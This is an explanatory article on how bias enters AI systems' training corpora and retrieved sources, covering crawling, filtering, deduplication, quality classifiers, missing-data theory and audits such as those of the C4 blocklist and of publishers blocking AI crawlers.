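# Bias in the training data and knowledge bases of AI systems

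## What bias in an AI system's sources means

AI systems such as chatbots and search assistants build their answers from text that people wrote, mostly for other purposes. Bias in these sources is a systematic difference between the text and what it should represent. Before a model can learn from a document, someone has to write it, a crawler (a program that follows links and copies pages) has to reach it, and the developer's filters have to let it through. Some documents are more likely than others to get through each step. The resulting answers can be incomplete, slanted or more confident than the evidence supports.

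### The two routes to an answer

An AI system can answer a question using what it learned in training, before the question was asked, or using documents it retrieves afterward. Many systems do both.

A model learns from a collection of text called a corpus. Most developers take at least part of their corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of the web each month. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, stress that these snapshots are not a random sample of the internet. The crawl spread outward from a crowdsourced list of addresses dating from 2008. It favours wikis, news sites and blogs, and is heavily skewed towards English.

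Filtering comes next. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose the exact make-up of their corpora, as *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 language models together with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, repetitive text, very short or very long pages and pages without English cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. The developers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score, and used high-scoring text more often. One example in the paper drops the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeats the top 5% seven times.

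In pretraining, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in the corpus. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. The finished model has no searchable copy of the documents, only numbers shaped by their wording and frequency. Post-training then trains the model further on example answers and on human or automated ratings. This changes how the model responds and can add preferences beyond those learned from the corpus.

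Unlike training, retrieval selects documents anew for each question. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain in which the question determines which documents the system fetches, and the system then generates an answer from them. This can supply what training lacked. Olmo 3's crawled pages stop at the end of 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia at March 2023, so anything later has to come from a search. But a search returns only a handful of the documents on a subject, so the retrieved sources are a selection too.

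### Selection as arithmetic

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) defines data selection bias as the systematic error that results from the choice of training text. Statistics offers a sharper version. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, analysed a learner that ought to see examples from one distribution but receives only those that some process lets through. Their result, rearranged, is

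p_train(x) = s(x) p(x) / Z

Here p(x) is the share of documents of type x in the material the corpus should represent, s(x) is the chance that such a document survives selection, and p_train(x) is its share in the corpus. Z is the average chance of survival across all documents, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to one. A type of document gains share if its survival rate is above average and loses share if it is below. If every document has the same chance of survival, s(x) equals Z, the two cancel, and the corpus keeps its original proportions however much text is removed. Olmo 3's developers discarded 96% of their crawl, which would bias the corpus only if they discarded some types of document at higher rates than others.

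Suppose a collection has 800 documents from group A and 200 from group B, where the groups could be two dialects, two countries or two schools of thought. If 90% of A's documents and 50% of B's survive the filters, 720 and 100 remain. The overall survival rate, Z, is then 820/1,000, or 0.82, and B's share falls from 20% to 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.82, or 12.2%. A rule about spelling or page length can cause this without anyone intending to disadvantage group B, if B's pages break the rule more often.

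B's share would still be 12.2% if we started with a billion documents. In the original example, adding another filter with the same survival rates would lower B's share to 7.2%, because the rates multiply, leaving 648 documents from A and 50 from B.

The formula also covers repetition if s(x) is the average number of copies of a document in the final corpus. In Olmo 3, web pages about mathematics made up 34.1 billion tokens of the pool of cleaned text and 152 billion tokens of the training mix, so each page appeared about four and a half times on average. Their share rose from under 0.4% of the pool to 2.6% of the mix.

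Anyone who knows s(x) can restore the original shares by giving each surviving document a weight of Z/s(x), which is 1.64 for a B document and 0.91 for an A document. Cortes and colleagues add the condition that every type of document must have had some chance of survival, since a type with an s(x) of zero leaves no documents to weight.

### Which losses the surviving documents can reveal

Knowing s(x) is difficult and depends on why the documents are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations. *Missing data in ecology* (Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues, 2025) explains them with a survey of US wetlands that scores the health of each site's vegetation from 0 to 100. Some of these scores could be missing.

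- **Missing completely at random.** The chance of losing a score has nothing to do with any of the values. The lost scores are distributed like the ones that remain.
- **Missing at random, given what is observed.** Woody wetlands lose their scores more often than grassy ones, but among woody wetlands the lost and surviving scores are alike, and the same holds among grassy ones. The usual short name, "missing at random", misleads people, because the loss is plainly uneven overall.
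- **Missing not at random.** The chance of losing a score depends on the score itself, even among wetlands of the same type. This would happen if survey crews tended to skip the most degraded sites.

The same applies to documents. A disk failure that erases arbitrary documents loses them completely at random. In the example of the 1,000 documents, the loss is random given the group if half of B's documents are lost regardless of what they contain. The remaining 100 can then represent the original 200, as long as someone recorded the original number of B documents.

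Now suppose that 30 of the 100 surviving B documents report that a certain medical treatment failed. If the filter ignored content, about 60 of the original 200 did so. If it removed such reports more readily than others, the 100 lost documents might have included 90 of them, for a total of 120. The surviving documents are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on them alone can show whether the original number was 60 or 120. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) makes the general point that the conditions that define the kinds of missing data are not visible in the data, and that an analyst needs a model of what caused the loss. Some such models have testable consequences, so the data occasionally rule one out. Dumelle and colleagues are less hopeful, and call assumptions about the cause challenging, "if not impossible", to evaluate directly.

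AI developers can examine only some of the text missing from their training data. A developer who filters a crawl can sample the discarded pages to see what is in them, but nobody has the pages that the crawler never reached or that nobody wrote. Those losses are also the most likely to depend on content, since people who fear punishment for an opinion are less likely to publish it. Collecting more text through the same channels does not help. Similarly, Frauen and colleagues observe that when automated judges favour long answers, more data of the same kind only makes the biased estimate more precise.

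### Omission, slant and misplaced confidence

The most obvious result of selection is omission, where s(x) is zero or close to it. For example, Olmo 3's language filter prevents the model from learning a fact from that crawl if the fact appears on Javanese pages but not on English ones.

Slant is subtler, because the subject is still covered and only the proportions have changed. In the example above, A's documents outnumbered B's by four to one before filtering and by more than seven to one afterwards, so A's answer appears that much more often in the data on any question that divides the two groups. Ziems and colleagues report that an active minority of users produces most web content, and that these users come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Quality filters can skew the data in the same direction. Ziems and colleagues cite evidence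 that filters modelled on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Misplaced confidence is the hardest effect of biased sources to notice, and it has been measured best in opinion surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the official count. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake among US adults by 17 percentage points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. Yet it had a far smaller margin of error than the panel, because the usual formulas account for the number of responses but not for who chose to respond.

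Bradley and colleagues show why with an exact decomposition:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n the number of responses, σ the spread of the true values, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded that person. With about 255 million US adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of roughly 0.01 is enough to produce an error of 17 points. The same pattern appeared in India, where, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands*, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overstated vaccination by 37 points on average, and one with 2,700 responses by 14.

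The parallel with text is loose, because a language model doesn't report a margin of error. But here too, documents in a selected collection can agree because of how they were selected. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a model distinguishes continuations of a text by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. If the documents that contradicted a claim are missing from the training data, the claim becomes the likely continuation, and the model states it as fluently as any other. The paper also argues that generative systems have no internal means of testing or withdrawing a claim. This is less of a worry for a system that looks up documents before it answers, provided that those documents did not go through the same selection.

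### Biased compared with what

Measuring any of these effects requires choosing a reference population to compare the corpus with. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on removing bias from language models, defines bias as a systematic, non-random deviation of a model's outputs from a reference distribution.

The choice of reference can determine whether a model is found to be biased. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) measured how strongly language models associate occupations with male and female words, then compared the results with an even split between the sexes and with the actual make-up of each occupation in US labour statistics, where dental assistants, for example, are 92% female. The Llama and Qwen models showed no bias when compared with the even split, but notable bias when compared with the real proportions. A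 model's own answers can also change depending on whether it is asked what is or what ought to be. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Qwen3-32B switched between "equal" and "not equal" verdicts in 36% of scenarios when the question changed from descriptive to normative.

The size of a measured bias also depends on whether the data is compared with one country or the whole world. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compares BOLD, a set of prompts for testing the text that models generate, with US population figures. Hispanic people account for 1.3% of the prompts about race but 18.7% of the US population. Non-Christian subjects account for 73% of the prompts about religion, against 37% in the US figures, but that gap nearly disappears when the comparison is with the world, where about seven in ten people are not Christian.

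A corpus cannot match everything it is meant to represent, so somebody has to choose which variables count. The statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to his colleagues in 1895, compared a good sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that this ideal is out of reach because the sample would have to match on every variable and every combination of variables at once.

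An AI system's sources are often expected to match the world's people, published opinion, or the best evidence. These standards soon conflict, for example on whether a popular herbal remedy works. A corpus that matched the world's people would give weight to millions of users who have never written about the remedy. One that matched published opinion would favour whoever writes most, including sellers. One that matched the best evidence would give a few careful trials more weight than all of them, which would make it very unrepresentative of humanity.

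The conflict between choosing reliable sources and choosing typical ones is older than computers. Chasalow and Levy describe how the US Department of Agriculture once relied on volunteer crop reporters, valued for judging harvests better than their neighbours did. In the 1920s, after doubts about accuracy, the department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms. The qualities that had made the volunteers trustworthy now made them untypical, and the department eventually solved the problem with random sampling.

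Developers may aim for none of the three. Ettinger and colleagues chose Olmo 3's mix of topics by training many small models on different mixes and picking the proportions they predicted would do best on a suite of tests. The chosen mix has far more science and software than the web does, so it is strongly slanted relative to the web, though close to optimal for the test suite.

On factual questions, an AI system's output should be compared with the best evidence. Epistemic distortion is a systematic gap between what the full evidence supports and what the system asserts, omits or is confident of. A skewed corpus does not always cause distortion. For example, if groups A and B agree about the boiling point of water, losing half of B's pages does no harm. Even a corpus that represents everyone's views accurately can cause distortion on questions that most people get wrong. On matters of taste,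 faith or political value, evidence alone settles little, so it is fairer to compare the output with the range of views people hold.

Users need more than a list of citations to detect distortion in an AI system's output. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) says users should be able to find out what evidence supports a claim, how strongly it does so, and what omissions shape the output. Information about omissions is the hardest to provide, because readers cannot open a source that was filtered out before training the way they can open a cited one.

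## What the web records and what crawlers may collect

A crawler can copy only what somebody has put online, so the first selection happens before any software runs. People pass on much of what they know by talking and showing each other, such as which stretch of a river is safe to cross, what a village remembers of a famine, or which clinic treats its patients badly. Until someone writes such things down, they cannot enter a corpus, and nobody can count how many are missing. Omissions from what people do write are easier to measure.

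### Facts too obvious to mention

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), use the term "reporting bias" for the difference between the world and its description in text. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, yet mentions of plane crashes were more than twice as common.

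Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why the frequency of things in text doesn't match their frequency in the world. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they say that speakers try to be informative, so people mention that a man has one leg but not that a man has two. People also write about what interests them, however rare it is. A program that treats the two frequencies as the same will therefore make mistakes. Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its entries for that period covered only famous people. People are affected too. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals fit the inadequate information about colour in what sighted people say.

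Small language models inherited the bias. "Green banana" is much more common in Google's collection of digitised books than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, ranked green first as the colour of most bananas. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on 198 objects that have one typical colour. Choosing the colour that appears most often next to the object's name gave the right answer for 43.9% of them, and RoBERTa did no better. But the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, two much bigger models, scored 82.3% and 80.8% when given five examples.

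The larger models may have learned the typical colour from longer passages, which the word counts don't cover. Gordon and Van Durme had already pointed out that text often implies what it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually break.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-2B, a corpus of captioned images from the web, for words about position, number, time and negation, then checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions describe where one visible thing is relative to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black". OpenCLIP models trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31% on a test with four possible spatial relations, where guessing scores 25%. Larger models did not consistently score better.

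In a second experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 photographs. Under the standard instructions of an existing dataset, two captions contained a negation and two described what came before or after the scene. When the instructions explicitly asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44, so people can supply the missing information when they have a reason to. These gaps are not permanent, since some generative models from 2024 already scored 98% on the spatial test, though the best score on negation was 65%. The two sets of results are compatible if scale helps only with facts that the text implies somewhere, because more of the usual captions add very little about left and right.

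### Whether a gap can wrong someone

Gaps in what the web records can be unjust when the missing knowledge belongs to people whom others have ignored, though no one is wronged because the web seldom mentions breathing. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in a 2007 book that a person can be wronged specifically as a knower, and called this epistemic injustice.

One form, testimonial injustice, occurs when prejudice makes a listener give someone's word less credit than it deserves. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where the authorities repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water before academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. The other form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of an experience. The Internet Encyclopedia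 of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of women whose husbands, doctors and friends were suspicious of their accounts of postpartum depression before it was a recognised condition.

Both can leave gaps in the written record. Kay and colleagues cite testimonial smothering, in which people who are used to being disbelieved stop testifying. In the previous section's terms, their accounts are missing not at random, since what they would have said is why they kept silent. And people can hardly write about an experience, or search for it, by name before it has one.

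Kay and colleagues argue that generative AI makes this worse by repeating the voices that dominate online and making them seem objective. Two of their examples concern gaps in what a model has learned. The image generator Midjourney, asked for group selfies from various periods of history, gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the same broad American smile. GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from the same airstrikes when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, and fewer in Hebrew than in Arabic. The Midjourney images come from one blogger's slideshow, so they illustrate the concern but don't show how common the problem is. The airstrike answers show that people get different facts in different languages, but not which part of the training caused the difference.

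Some of these gaps may not be epistemic injustices. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, points out that Fricker sets aside unfair distributions of goods such as education and information, because they don't look distinctively epistemic. If a village is missing from the web because it has no affordable connection, the unfairness seems to be of this distributive kind. Fricker's central cases of testimonial injustice also require a prejudiced hearer, and a crawler has no prejudice against the people whose pages it misses. Hermeneutical injustice, however, needs no individual culprit, since the fault lies in a society's shared concepts. The charge of epistemic injustice is therefore most convincing when people's accounts are missing because others disbelieved them or had no words for what they described.

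### Where the collected pages come from

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to establish which parts of the world a corpus covers. They examined all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora made from Common Crawl, and assigned a country or territory to 25.6% of them. Their program never read the documents. It worked from the web addresses, trying these clues in order:

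1. An explicit country setting in the address, such as "gl=US".
2. A match in a table of 1.3 million known sites and sections of sites, such as lemonde.fr or pwc.com/uk.
3. A country code elsewhere in the address, as in uk.airbnb.com.
4. A national ending such as .de or .fr. The program ignored .tv, .ai and similar endings, which companies use all over the world.

To build the table, Al Ghussin and colleagues sampled Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026. Each record counted as a vote for a country, with more weight if its address was consistent with the declared language settings of the server and the page.

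They also sorted the material by cultural topic and found some for every region, but the amounts differed more than a hundredfold between regions. Combinations of language and country differ far more. British English has 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi has 546. Much of the text tied to a region may be in English. The main local languages other than English supply 5% of the Caribbean's documents and under 1% of Oceania's, compared with 76% of Central Asia's.

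The country labels are weak evidence of who wrote a page. An Egyptian recipe in Arabic can have a .com address and be hosted on a French server, and its author may live in neither country. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared samples of their labels with the server's location and with the locale the page declared. Even among the labels they rated most reliable, 22% matched the server's country and 41% matched the declared locale. These figures show how much the result depends on how a page's country is defined. They are not accuracy rates, because the three signals measure different things.

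The three-quarters of documents without a country label are not a random sample. An earlier version of the audit, which included only a small sample of the English text, assigned a country to 55% of its documents. The full version added 25.4 billion English documents and assigned a country to only 19% of them. Many English-language sites use .com, which doesn't indicate a country. This probably explains why British English, with its .uk addresses, came out as the largest group, ahead of American English. Because the earlier version included so little English text, it also showed almost no documents from the Caribbean, but the full version closed that gap.

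In a third of the language-country combinations that Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed by topic, more than half of the sampled documents came from a single site, so those labels describe a website more than a place. The topic labels are even less reliable, matching human annotators' consensus in only 22% of cases. The hundredfold difference is best read as a difference in how much text the method could link to each region.

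Reading the documents would avoid some of these errors. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label a text by the countries it is relevant to. Language alone does not decide the label, so a Spanish-language article about Asian markets is not labelled Latin American. This method takes much more computation. At the speed they report for their largest model, labelling 30.9 billion documents would take about 320,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

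### How websites turn crawlers away

Since 1994, website owners have been able to mark pages as off limits to crawlers by publishing a file called robots.txt, which lists which crawlers may visit which parts of the site. For example, an owner can ask OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away from every page by adding an entry that names it and disallows "/". The file doesn't block crawlers, so their operators can ignore it.

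In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to compare the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, looking for rules against 63 AI crawlers and related programs. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one of these programs, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. If sites without a file are included, the figures are 58% and 7%. Popularity does not fully explain the difference. The gap is recent. Only 23% of reputable sites had such a rule in September 2023, but half did by January 2024.

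Some sites go further and refuse to send a page to any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting homepages under the names of two crawlers associated with Anthropic. Under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. In their robots.txt files, 42% of reputable sites barred ClaudeBot, but only 3% of misinformation sites did. Misinformation sites therefore block ClaudeBot more often than one would expect from their robots.txt files.

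### Whether training corpora are getting worse

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that in May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites with a robots.txt file barred CCBot, the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl, against 3.1% of misinformation sites. If CCBot obeyed every rule, the misinformation sites' share of all the accessible sites in the study would rise from 17% to 27%. This calculation covers a list of mostly English-language sites rather than the whole web, and it counts a large newspaper and a small blog equally. The researchers did not examine any training corpus, so their results do not establish that AI systems now learn from less reliable pages, and the actual change could be much smaller.

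One reason for doubt is that crawlers may not obey robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not test compliance themselves, but they cite research that found major AI crawlers generally respect the file, and another study that found only moderate compliance, partly because some bots use false names. In June 2024 the search company Perplexity made headlines for ignoring robots.txt, and the next month 26 reputable sites in the study tightened their restrictions on its crawler. When crawlers ignore these restrictions, publishers' text still enters the corpus without their consent.

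A crawler that complies with a new block still keeps the pages it collected earlier. A newspaper that barred CCBot in 2024 may still have years of articles in Common Crawl's older snapshots, so such blocks mainly affect recent reporting.

Publishers can also block crawlers and sell access separately. The Associated Press, for instance, agreed in 2023 to license part of its text archive to OpenAI. Counts of robots.txt files do not show such deals, and companies seldom publish their full terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the blocked text is used for training under licence. One company's licence does not let Common Crawl collect the text, so corpora that anyone can download could lose more good journalism than the private corpora of companies that can pay for it.

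Finally, developers can remove unreliable sites after the crawl with blocklists or quality filters. If they removed every misinformation site, those sites would make up none of the corpus, no matter how many newspapers had withdrawn. But the newspapers' articles would still be missing.

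## How filters decide which text is kept

Most filters that developers apply to crawled pages check features that a program can assess quickly across billions of pages, such as length or resemblance to text the developers consider good. Few check whether a page is true. A typical pipeline identifies each page's language, applies rules about its form, drops pages with banned words, removes copies, and scores the remaining pages with a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort text into categories. Developers vary the order and often skip a step.

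### Language and form

A language identifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer sets a cutoff for keeping it. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) list cutoffs from 0.50 for Meta's LLaMA models to 0.99 for C4, a corpus discussed below. To find out whose pages such filters remove, they collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They inferred each owner's interests, occupation and location from this page, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site.

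One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed a different test for English. The gap had two causes. The identifiers sometimes mistook the names of products, people and places for another language. Other pages were bilingual, for example with the same text in English and Chinese, and developers usually apply the test to the whole page. Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four language identifiers after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length, so the topics of Asian websites do not explain the gap. The study may understate the losses because it left out pages that failed the first test.

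Next come rules about form. Many developers use a set that DeepMind published with its Gopher model in 2021. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus in more than a thousand languages, gives these requirements among others:

- The page has between 50 and 100,000 words.
- It has at most one symbol, such as a hash sign, for every ten words.
- Bullet points number at most 90% of the lines, and ellipses at most 30%.
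- Duplicate lines make up at most 10% of the characters.
- At least two very common words, such as "the" or "of" in English, appear on the page.

The developers of FineWeb2 kept some filter limits the same for all languages but adjusted others, such as those on average word length. Idahl and colleagues found that the same pipeline still produced quite different mixtures of text in six European languages. They warn that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

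In the *AboutMe* study, the Gopher rules removed 19% of pages from websites about law and 47% from those about women's fashion. Many of the fashion pages listed product names next to photographs and contained little continuous prose. Lucy and colleagues had expected the rules to remove a smaller share of pages from organisations than from individuals, because organisations can afford editors, but the rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. A model probably loses little knowledge when the rules remove a shop's price list, but they also remove pages by illustrators and photographers, who publish much of their work as images.

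### The C4 blocklist

The best-known audit of a filter examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers made C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and used it to train their T5 models. They removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was created to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and it includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

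In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without the blocklist to examine what it removed. The blocklist cut the number of documents by 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed documents were therefore about three times as long on average as the ones that stayed, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

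Most of the removed text was not pornography. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The list mostly caught what it was meant to catch on these pages, but when the researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including several that discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

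In the most widely quoted result, the blocklist removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The survival rates in the selection formula are therefore 0.58, 0.68 and 0.94.

These figures depend on a weak classifier. It learned which words are typical of each group from 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from, but web pages are a different kind of text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics, to check C4 documents that the classifier had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the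 others were lists of search terms and names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne.

The 42% figure is therefore a removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles that of certain tweets, and the true rate for African American English could be higher or lower. The blocklist also includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. If that word also raises the classifier's score for the dialect, the two measurements are not independent. Deas and colleagues used another program to look for grammatical constructions such as "he running", without "is", and found that all 17 they tracked became rarer after the blocklist was applied. They searched only documents that the first classifier had picked out, so this supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

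The classifier assigned only about 0.11% of C4's documents to African American English without the blocklist, and about 0.07% with it. Most of the dialect's scarcity must therefore have other causes, such as what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects, C4's other filters, or the classifier's failure to recognise the dialect.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined the C4 list using English sentences from a 2024 crawl that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these sentences, the C4 list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The bias depends on which words a list contains. A separate list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones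 because it lacks words associated with trans people.

Every sentence in this comparison had already triggered a filter, so the percentages are not removal rates for all mentions of a group. The study reports that two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences. That figure may overstate how often the filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

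### Removing copies

The web is full of copied text, and deduplication removes most of it. Exact copies are easy to find. Many developers find near-copies with a method called MinHash, as in *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an openly released language model. A program breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words, uses a fixed formula to turn each run into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. It repeats this with many other formulas. The more runs two pages have in common, the more of their smallest numbers match, so the program can compare short lists of numbers instead of whole pages.

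Removing duplicate text can change a corpus more than any rule about bad words. It eliminated three-quarters of the documents that had passed Olmo 3's earlier filters. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) reports that removing duplicated and templated text cut nearly half the articles and about 58% of the words from the Serbian Wikipedia.

Whether deduplication adds or removes bias depends on what the corpus is meant to represent. If 500 websites print the same press release, a deduplicated corpus contains it once, which misrepresents how often it appears on the web but better reflects how many separate texts exist. In the Serbian case, the frequencies of common words moved closer to those of a general collection of Serbian after deduplication, which suggests that the copies had been distorting them. But MinHash compares wording, so it would still treat 500 paraphrases of one press release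 as separate documents.

### Classifiers that compare pages with Wikipedia and books

The pages that remain are mostly readable, but developers often want only the best of them. The older kind of quality classifier learns from a reference set of text that the developers regard as good and a random sample of the crawl. OpenAI's reference set for GPT-3 consisted of Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The training program finds the words and phrases that best distinguish the two sets, and the classifier then scores every crawled page by how closely it resembles the reference set.

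Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of an ideal classifier of this kind as

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common a document of type x is in the reference set, and p_crawl(x) is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose that match reports make up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the crawl. Their score is 2/3. If recipes make up 4% of the reference set and 8% of the crawl, their score is 1/3, even though the reference set has twice as many recipes as match reports. A page does well if it is typical of the reference set and also untypical of the web.

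Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a crawl. The models' accuracy on a test of school science questions generally rose, but with most reference sets, strict filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference set. This happened because the classifier also gives low scores to reference documents that resemble ordinary web pages. The filter works mainly by discarding noise, and the text it keeps resembles only part of what the developers chose as examples of good text.

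A related method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and keeps the pages that this model predicts well. The two methods can disagree even when both use Wikipedia. When Lucy and colleagues compared how they scored 50 topics, the correlation was only 0.38. Scores also depend on the reference set. Classifiers whose reference sets included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news websites, while those that learned from Wikipedia's own articles favoured entertainment and science. Any gaps in Wikipedia can therefore affect which unrelated text is kept. As a small example, the filter in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) checks how many of a page's five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. The paper acknowledges that this lowers the scores of news articles with many Somali names.

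### Whose writing scores well

School newspapers are a good test of these classifiers because students all over the United States write about similar subjects in them. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools and scored them with a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter. They then compared each school's average score with data about its area.

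Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher, or where the share of residents in urban areas was 14 points higher. Together, the measured characteristics of the schools and their areas accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools.

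Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. If members of a group write more often about food or their own lives, these differences can disadvantage them even if their dialect has no effect on the scores.

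Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. This is their most important result for epistemic distortion. The scores were also a poor measure of writing quality. Scores on 12,100 English-language exam essays varied far more with the essay question than with the examiner's grade, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction.

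*AboutMe* covers working adults rather than students. Lucy and colleagues simulated a filter that removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. When a classifier like GPT-3's scored the pages, the filter removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. A filter that kept only the top 10% kept 38% of the pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average. A page's topic usually predicted its score better than its owner's region did, and the researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP. These classifiers seem to select mainly by subject, and what people write about depends on their jobs and interests.

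*Data Caricatures* tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web documents classed as African American English and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English documents. Two of the other three used Wikipedia in their reference sets, so a formal reference set doesn't always produce this bias. But Deas and colleagues chose documents for which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 their own annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the labels in that range. The filters may have been right to give some of these documents, such as lists of search terms, low scores.

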